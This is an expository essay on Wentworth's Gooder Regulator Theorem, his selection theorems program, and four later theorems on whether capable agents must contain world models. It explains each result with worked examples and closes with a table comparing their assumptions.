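Wentworth did not plan to write the paper his readers wanted. He told the commenter on neural networks that the theorem was a side project within a more promising line of work, on when a regulator's model mirrors the *structure* of its environment and not only its input-output behavior. When the commenter suggested a grant to hire a coauthor, Wentworth answered that the money would be easy enough to get, but that hiring people is a pain.

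Wentworth's theorem leaves the structure of M open, because M can encode the posterior in any way. Suppose two regulators must store the state of a power grid. One stores the load on each line, and the other stores a single number that encodes the condition of the whole grid. Both can satisfy the theorem, but an engineer could find the entry for a particular power line only in the first.

Wentworth returned to such questions in September 2021, when he launched a research program with *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem describes which "type signature" of agent a selection process will favor in a broad class of environments. The type signature covers the form in which an agent represents components such as beliefs and goals, the inputs and outputs of those components, and how they are embedded in a lower-level physical system. He hoped to learn what evolution, markets or training tend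 to produce without following each process in detail.

The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, was one of Wentworth's examples. Suppose a bettor can stake any share of their wealth each round on an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but leaves only about a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten rounds. The Kelly rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Here that means staking 20 percent each round, which makes wealth grow by about 2 percent a round in the long run. In a market full of bettors, those who follow the rule will eventually hold most of the money, so selection favors the rule whatever the bettors ought to want.

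Two days after launching the program, Wentworth put his own result, by then called the Gooder Regulator Theorem, first in a list of existing selection theorems. Selection here favors good outcomes and small memories. The theorem adds a world model to the type signature, in the form of a probability distribution that the agent updates on its observations. Wentworth acknowledged that the theorem is limited on embedding, because it *assumes* that the agent's parts are arranged as in the causal diagram and then justifies calling one of them the model.

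He summarized the result as showing that the system's internal structure includes "an explicit Bayesian world model". "Explicit" goes too far, since M can be a label with no probabilities written in it. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent represents a goal, because utility is the standard used to select the agent and need not be represented anywhere inside it. By contrast, Wentworth's entry for the coherence theorems, which concern agents whose bets no other strategy can beat, includes both a probability distribution and a utility function.

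Charlie Steiner, commenting on the program, asked what stops anyone from choosing whichever description of an agent suits the purpose, with probabilistic beliefs in one application and true-or-false beliefs in another. Wentworth answered that the agent may not fit the chosen form. For example, a forecaster may think a river will either stay low or flood. A single best estimate between the two would describe a level the forecaster does not expect. Wentworth wanted selection theorems to show which descriptions fit.

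The program was received more warmly than the theorem, and its launch post came 25th in the 2021 vote. DragonGod, who reviewed the program, compared it to complexity theory, where researchers can prove that no method of sorting a list by comparing pairs of items will beat a certain speed, whatever computer runs it. DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold as people change how they build AI. DragonGod's main reservation was about the word "agent". A language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful but does not obviously fit that description, so DragonGod preferred to study whatever systems optimization produces, whether or not they are agents.

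The program also prompted the skeptical *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*. Its author had avoided criticizing the regulator theorem for fear of sounding dismissive, but did so once Wentworth proposed to look for more results like it.

Wentworth's later work on natural latents addresses which variables a world model should contain. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (March 2024), which links back to the regulator post, describes variables that satisfy two conditions, at least approximately. The parts of a system are independent of each other given the variable, and the variable can be worked out from any one of the parts. Suppose a biased die is rolled a thousand times and the rolls are divided into two halves. Either half is enough to estimate the bias, and once the bias is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second. Two observers who see different halves can therefore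 arrive at the same concept. The regulator theorem gives a reason for an agent to keep a posterior, and natural latents are a proposal for dividing that posterior into pieces that other minds would recognize.

### From agent-like behavior to agent-like structure

Alfred Harwood proved the entropy version of Wentworth's result during a fellowship with Alex Altair, who works on the foundations of agency. Both have since worked on whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, which they call the agent-like structure problem. By agent-like structure they usually mean a world model, a process that searches for good actions, and some representation of what the system values. Wentworth's theorem is relevant only to the world model.

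Harwood, Altair and Jose Faustino looked for help in control theory, where the internal model principle sounded promising. According to one of the principle's originators, a feedback controller has to contain a model of how its surroundings change. Harwood examined whether the principle's abstract version could serve as a selection theorem.

The principle concerns a controller that keeps a system within a set of good states. A feedback controller responds to error, which is zero in a good state, so the controller receives no input there and its next state depends only on its present state. If the system still stays within the good set, and the environment is described at a suitable level of detail, the theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between the states of the controller and those of the environment. One can then predict how the environment will change by watching the controller.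 Harwood considers the proof sound, and in one way he prefers this notion of a model to the one in the regulator theorems, where S is a single random state with no dynamics.

Harwood objects that the correspondence may be only a correlation. Two accurate clocks in different towns "model" each other in this sense, but moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. He also retells an example of a radioactive rock on a shore, taken from a critique of the principle. High and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock stays where the first wave leaves it. Its radioactivity decays at a known rate, which reveals whether an even or odd number of hours has passed.

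| Where the rock lies | Even number of hours passed | Odd number of hours passed |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High wave | Low wave |
| Seabed | Low wave | High wave |

The rock's position and radioactivity together reveal the current wave, and the rock meets the principle's conditions. Yet it controls nothing, and if the waves became irregular, its state would soon stop matching them. Harwood adds that the principle covers only the good states. It doesn't explain how a controller reaches them, and an agent that steers the world out of bad states also needs to represent those bad states.

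Wentworth's theorem avoids the problem with the rock because M depends causally on X and the regulator has to act on M under uncertainty. But the theorem requires nothing about how S changes over time, which is the one thing the internal model principle captures. Harwood suggested trying to combine the two approaches, so that a controller would have to both respond to its environment and model the environment's dynamics.

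## Four later theorems on whether capable agents need models

Wentworth's theorem assumes that the regulator plays optimally, has to carry information from one time to another, stores as little as possible, and faces a sufficiently rich set of games. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 reach related results from other assumptions. Three of them cite Wentworth, but none uses his theorem in its proofs, and each uses "model" in a different sense.

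### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Of the four theorems, Virgo and colleagues' requires the least of the agent. They cite Wentworth's post as showing that the 1970 theorem proves less than its title claims, and they set out to prove something that holds for every good regulator.

In their set-up, the agent's internal state determines its action. The environment responds and sends back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. They call such a collection a regulating set.

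Suppose a tank should always hold between 1 and 4 liters. Each step, the level rises by 1 liter if the valve is open and falls by 1 liter if it is closed. A float closes the valve when the level reaches 4 and opens it when the level drops to 1. If the tank starts with 2 liters and an open valve, it stays within the limits forever. The valve is then open only at levels 1, 2 and 3 and closed only at levels 2, 3 and 4, so an observer can treat each valve position as a belief that the level is one of the three at which that position occurs.

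These beliefs change consistently with the evidence. Someone who knew that the level was 1, 2 or 3 and that the tank then filled for one step would conclude that the level was now 2, 3 or 4. A signal from the float would narrow this to 4, and the absence of a signal would narrow it to 2 or 3. The valve has only two states, so it cannot keep all these distinctions. The definition allows for this by letting the agent forget. A new belief may include possibilities that the evidence rules out, but it must include every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

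Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator this way. Each agent state stands for the set of environment states that are paired with it in the regulating set. The proof is short because "the system never leaves the regulating set" and "the beliefs update consistently" are the same condition.

Because the theorem is this general, the model may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence, and most systems lie somewhere between the two. The model also depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what counts as good, and which regulating set to use. Another observer could choose a different regulating set and attribute different beliefs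 to the same valve.

This theorem keeps almost none of Wentworth's conditions. The agent only has to stay within acceptable limits, it can store any amount of information, and it has only one task. It may have to carry information forward, as the valve does, but the doorstop shows that this isn't always necessary.

### Recovering an environment from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. They prove that one can calculate such an approximation from the behavior of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

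The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The transition probabilities do not change over time. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

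The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability P. The agent has to press the button 50 times, and its first move commits it to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome, which is "more than k" for small k and "at most k" for large k. The value of k at which the agent switches is close to the median number of openings, so a switch at 25 implies P is about 25/50.

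An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by so much. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Fifty attempts correspond to a goal depth of 101, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the opening move takes one. If P = 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible policy (δ = 0), the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If its success rate can be as low as half the best possible (δ = 0.5), the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. A direct calculation shows that even the agent with δ = 0.5 has to switch between k = 23 and k = 27, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04, which is less than either bound.

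The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, as long as the failure rate δ is below 1. An agent that often fails at very long tasks may therefore still need accurate knowledge of its environment. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens only 1 percent of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.014 even for a perfect agent, so the agent could behave as though the door never opened.

Agents with only immediate goals do not need a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Its policy lists the best action for each such goal. If all actions had the same effects, every action would be equally good, so any such list would be optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. The list therefore places no limits on the probabilities.

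Richens and colleagues share Wentworth's complaint about the 1970 theorem and cite him for it. They agree that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model, since such a policy could be constant.

To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They let agents explore it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, using ten agents for each length. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depth 200. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good when the agents did well on average.

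Goals deeper than 200 brought no further improvement, probably because the agents' own models were no more accurate. In 10,000 steps, an agent observes each pair of state and action 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. The agents also planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can extract a model from behavior, but it does not test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

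The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it is a behavioral result in the earlier sense. It would apply even to a table that lists an action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem relaxes Wentworth's optimality requirement, keeps a rich set of tasks, and drops the limited memory and the hidden state.

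The theorem by Richens and colleagues also concerns a different kind of knowledge. Wentworth's M contains information about the current state, and his theorem does not cover where the regulator's knowledge of the rules is stored. Richens and colleagues show that this knowledge must be somewhere in the policy. In a 2024 forerunner of this result, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

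### What memory has to keep apart

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent has to know when part of the state is hidden. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses this question and presents its answers as selection theorems. It cites the post that launched Wentworth's selection theorems program, but not his post on regulators.

The setup nevertheless resembles the one in Wentworth's proof. An agent has a history of actions and observations (his X), keeps some memory of it (his M), and then receives a bet (his Y). The bet specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as a light coming on after the agent presses two buttons. The agent bets for or against the event, and the actions follow.

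Nayebi measures performance by regret, here the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. Take two histories that end with the same observation. After one of them the light comes on with probability 0.75, and after the other with probability 0.25. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on the light with the same probability q in both. Its average success rate is then

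½[0.75q + 0.25(1 − q)] + ½[0.25q + 0.75(1 − q)] = 0.5,

whatever q is. An agent that could tell the histories apart would succeed 75 percent of the time, so the regret is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. If such confusions make up 10 percent of the cases in the evaluation, the average regret is at least 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033.

The general bound is

average regret ≥ q_c × 2γ/(1 + 2γ),

where q_c is the share of cases in which the memory confuses two histories that call for opposite bets, and γ is the least distance of the two probabilities from 0.5. In the example, γ = 0.25. The bound also works in reverse: an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can confuse such histories in at most 3 percent of cases.

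This is a quantitative version of the half of Wentworth's proof in which different posteriors require different memories. The agent doesn't have to be optimal and may choose at random, and its memory doesn't have to be small. But the bound covers only differences that reverse a confident bet. The agent may still have the same memory for a probability of 0.6 as for one of 0.9, as in the earlier example with only Game 1.

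For this reason, bets for or against an event do not reveal its probability. Nayebi proves this with a pair of environments in which an initial chance event decides whether all later observations will be 0 or all 1. If, for example, the chance of zeros is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, every bet has the same best answer in both, so even a perfect player behaves identically in them.

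The probabilities become visible if the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of success. The best choice is the event when its probability is above λ and the lottery when it is below. Nayebi offers this choice at K evenly spaced values of λ and estimates the probability as the fraction of them at which the agent picks the event. The average squared error is at most

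2r + 1/(4K²),

where r is the average regret. With ten lotteries and perfect play, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the typical error to as much as 0.15, because mistakes are cheap when λ is close to the true probability.

The lotteries serve the same purpose as the finely graded prices in the earlier betting example. Richens and colleagues needed long sequences of subgoals because they used the count of successes as a scale to compare a probability against. If a lottery supplies the scale, an event one step away is enough. So when an agent's immediate goals fail to reveal the odds, it is because they offer no such comparison, not simply because they are immediate.

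Nayebi also proves a version of Wentworth's one-to-one correspondence. A history's profile records, for every bet, whether the agent should confidently bet for the event, confidently bet against it, or treat it as too close to call. If two agents both have regret approaching zero, and each stores the same memory for any two histories with the same profile, then their memories correspond one-to-one. Neither agent can store the same memory for histories with different profiles without losing bets, so each agent's memories correspond one-to-one with the profiles. For example, if one agent stored colors and the other stored numbers, a dictionary could translate between them.

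This argument needs the strong assumption that whenever two histories have different profiles, there is at least one bet whose confident answer after one history is the *opposite* of its confident answer after the other. A bet that is clear after one history and too close to call after the other is not enough, since a memory that merged the two could still give a good answer to both. The agreement between the agents also depends on minimal memory, as in Wentworth's theorem. An agent that also stored the time of day could play just as well, but nobody could work out the time from the other agent's memory.

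### Two environments that look the same

One of Nayebi's corollaries concerns an agent whose circumstances can change without visible sign. If the change reverses a confident bet, the agent's memory must track it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite Wentworth, studies a similar problem for agents that act over many steps.

In Yamin and colleagues' setting, the agent sees the state but not which of several environments it is in. Suppose that in two of these environments, every good policy for some goal passes through the same state, but no action there is good in both. They prove that an agent close enough to optimal in both environments must tend to have different memories when it arrives at that state. As before, this is because an agent with the same memory would act the same way in both environments, and so could not act well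 in both.

They also calculate how different the memories must be. Let ρ be the probability of reaching the shared state, t the time of arrival (assumed to be the same in both environments), g the loss from a bad action there, d the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step, and ε the most by which the agent falls short of the optimum in either environment. Then the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, is at least 1 − 2ε/(ρdᵗg). With ρ = 1, d = 0.99, t = 10, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the distance is at least 0.78. If both environments were equally common, someone who saw only the agent's memory could then guess the environment correctly about 89 percent of the time.

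The later result requires that the two environments have no good action in common, a condition Wentworth's theorem also needs when several actions can tie for best. The later result relaxes the optimality requirement and does not require minimal memory. It also needs less variety than Wentworth's theorem, since one goal is enough if the two environments call for different actions.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called ForkWorld, where a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end to reach. In one environment the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. An agent that picks an arm without knowing the controls and sticks with it succeeds half the time. The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight runs per kind. They then tried to identify the environment from each agent's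 internal state at the fork, and to predict the next state from the internal state and the action.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in identifying the environment on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next state | Prediction error without the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers a window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
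| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, but told the environment | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, told the environment | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The agents with memory clearly did better, and their internal states distinguished the environments almost perfectly once they had tried an arm and come back. Lack of memory does not fully explain the lowest score, because an agent without memory could have reached 0.50 by committing to an arm, and this one often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Missing information does not explain why the recurrent networks fell short, since one that was given the environment's identity scored no higher than 0.78.

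On the first visit to the fork, identification was at chance for all four agents that had not been told the environment. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which takes the correct arm at once. No agent that has seen only the corridor can do this in both environments, so none can be close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply. ForkWorld illustrates how agents use memory to tell environments apart, but it does not test the theorem. A proper test would let the agent discover how the controls work before it reaches the fork.

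The predictions of the next state relate to another theorem in the paper. If an agent's memory is enough to estimate the values of a suitable set of one-step goals, one can decode approximate transition probabilities from it. This follows largely from the assumption, because the value of each of these goals is by definition an average over possible next states. In the experiment, three kinds of memory improved the predictions, which gives some support to the idea that they contain such information. However, the agent with the highest success rate among them had the worst predictions, so a higher success rate did not always come with a more decodable model.

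### Which of the assumptions matter

| Result | Performance required | Memory | State | Tasks | What the "model" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Optimal | Minimal | May be hidden | Some game separates any two different posteriors | Stored information that matches the posterior one-to-one |
| Virgo and colleagues | Stays within the good set | Any | May be hidden | One | Beliefs that an observer can attribute |
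| Richens and colleagues | Within a fixed factor of the best on every goal | Any | Visible | Many goals with several steps | Transition probabilities that one can calculate from the policy |
| Nayebi (main memory result) | Low regret on average | Any | May be hidden | Bets with opposite confident answers | Memory that keeps certain histories apart |
| Yamin and colleagues (main memory result) | Near-optimal in every environment | Any | Visible, but the environment is hidden | At least one goal that needs different actions in two environments | Memory that tends to differ between environments |

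Exact optimality is the easiest of Wentworth's conditions to relax. None of the later theorems requires it, and three of them show how the conclusion weakens as performance falls. An imperfect agent may ignore whatever seldom matters or makes little difference to its performance when it does.

The minimal-memory condition is harder to replace. Nayebi's main memory result and that of Yamin and colleagues do without it, so neither rules out an agent that records its full history. Nayebi has to restore the condition to show that two agents' memories match. Wentworth's theorem still has a stronger conclusion than either main result, because it also establishes what the regulator leaves out of its memory.

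An agent that sees the full state may still need to know how its actions change it. If the state is partly hidden, the agent may also need a posterior over the state. Nayebi comes closest to covering this second case, because the bets concern future observations, which depend on both the hidden state and the effects of actions.

How much of a model the agent needs depends most on the variety of tasks. Virgo and colleagues require only one task, and their theorem applies even to a doorstop. Yamin and colleagues require just enough variety to separate two environments, and conclude that the agent's memory separates them. To recover actual probabilities, Richens and colleagues have to vary the number of successes, and Nayebi has to vary the odds of a lottery.
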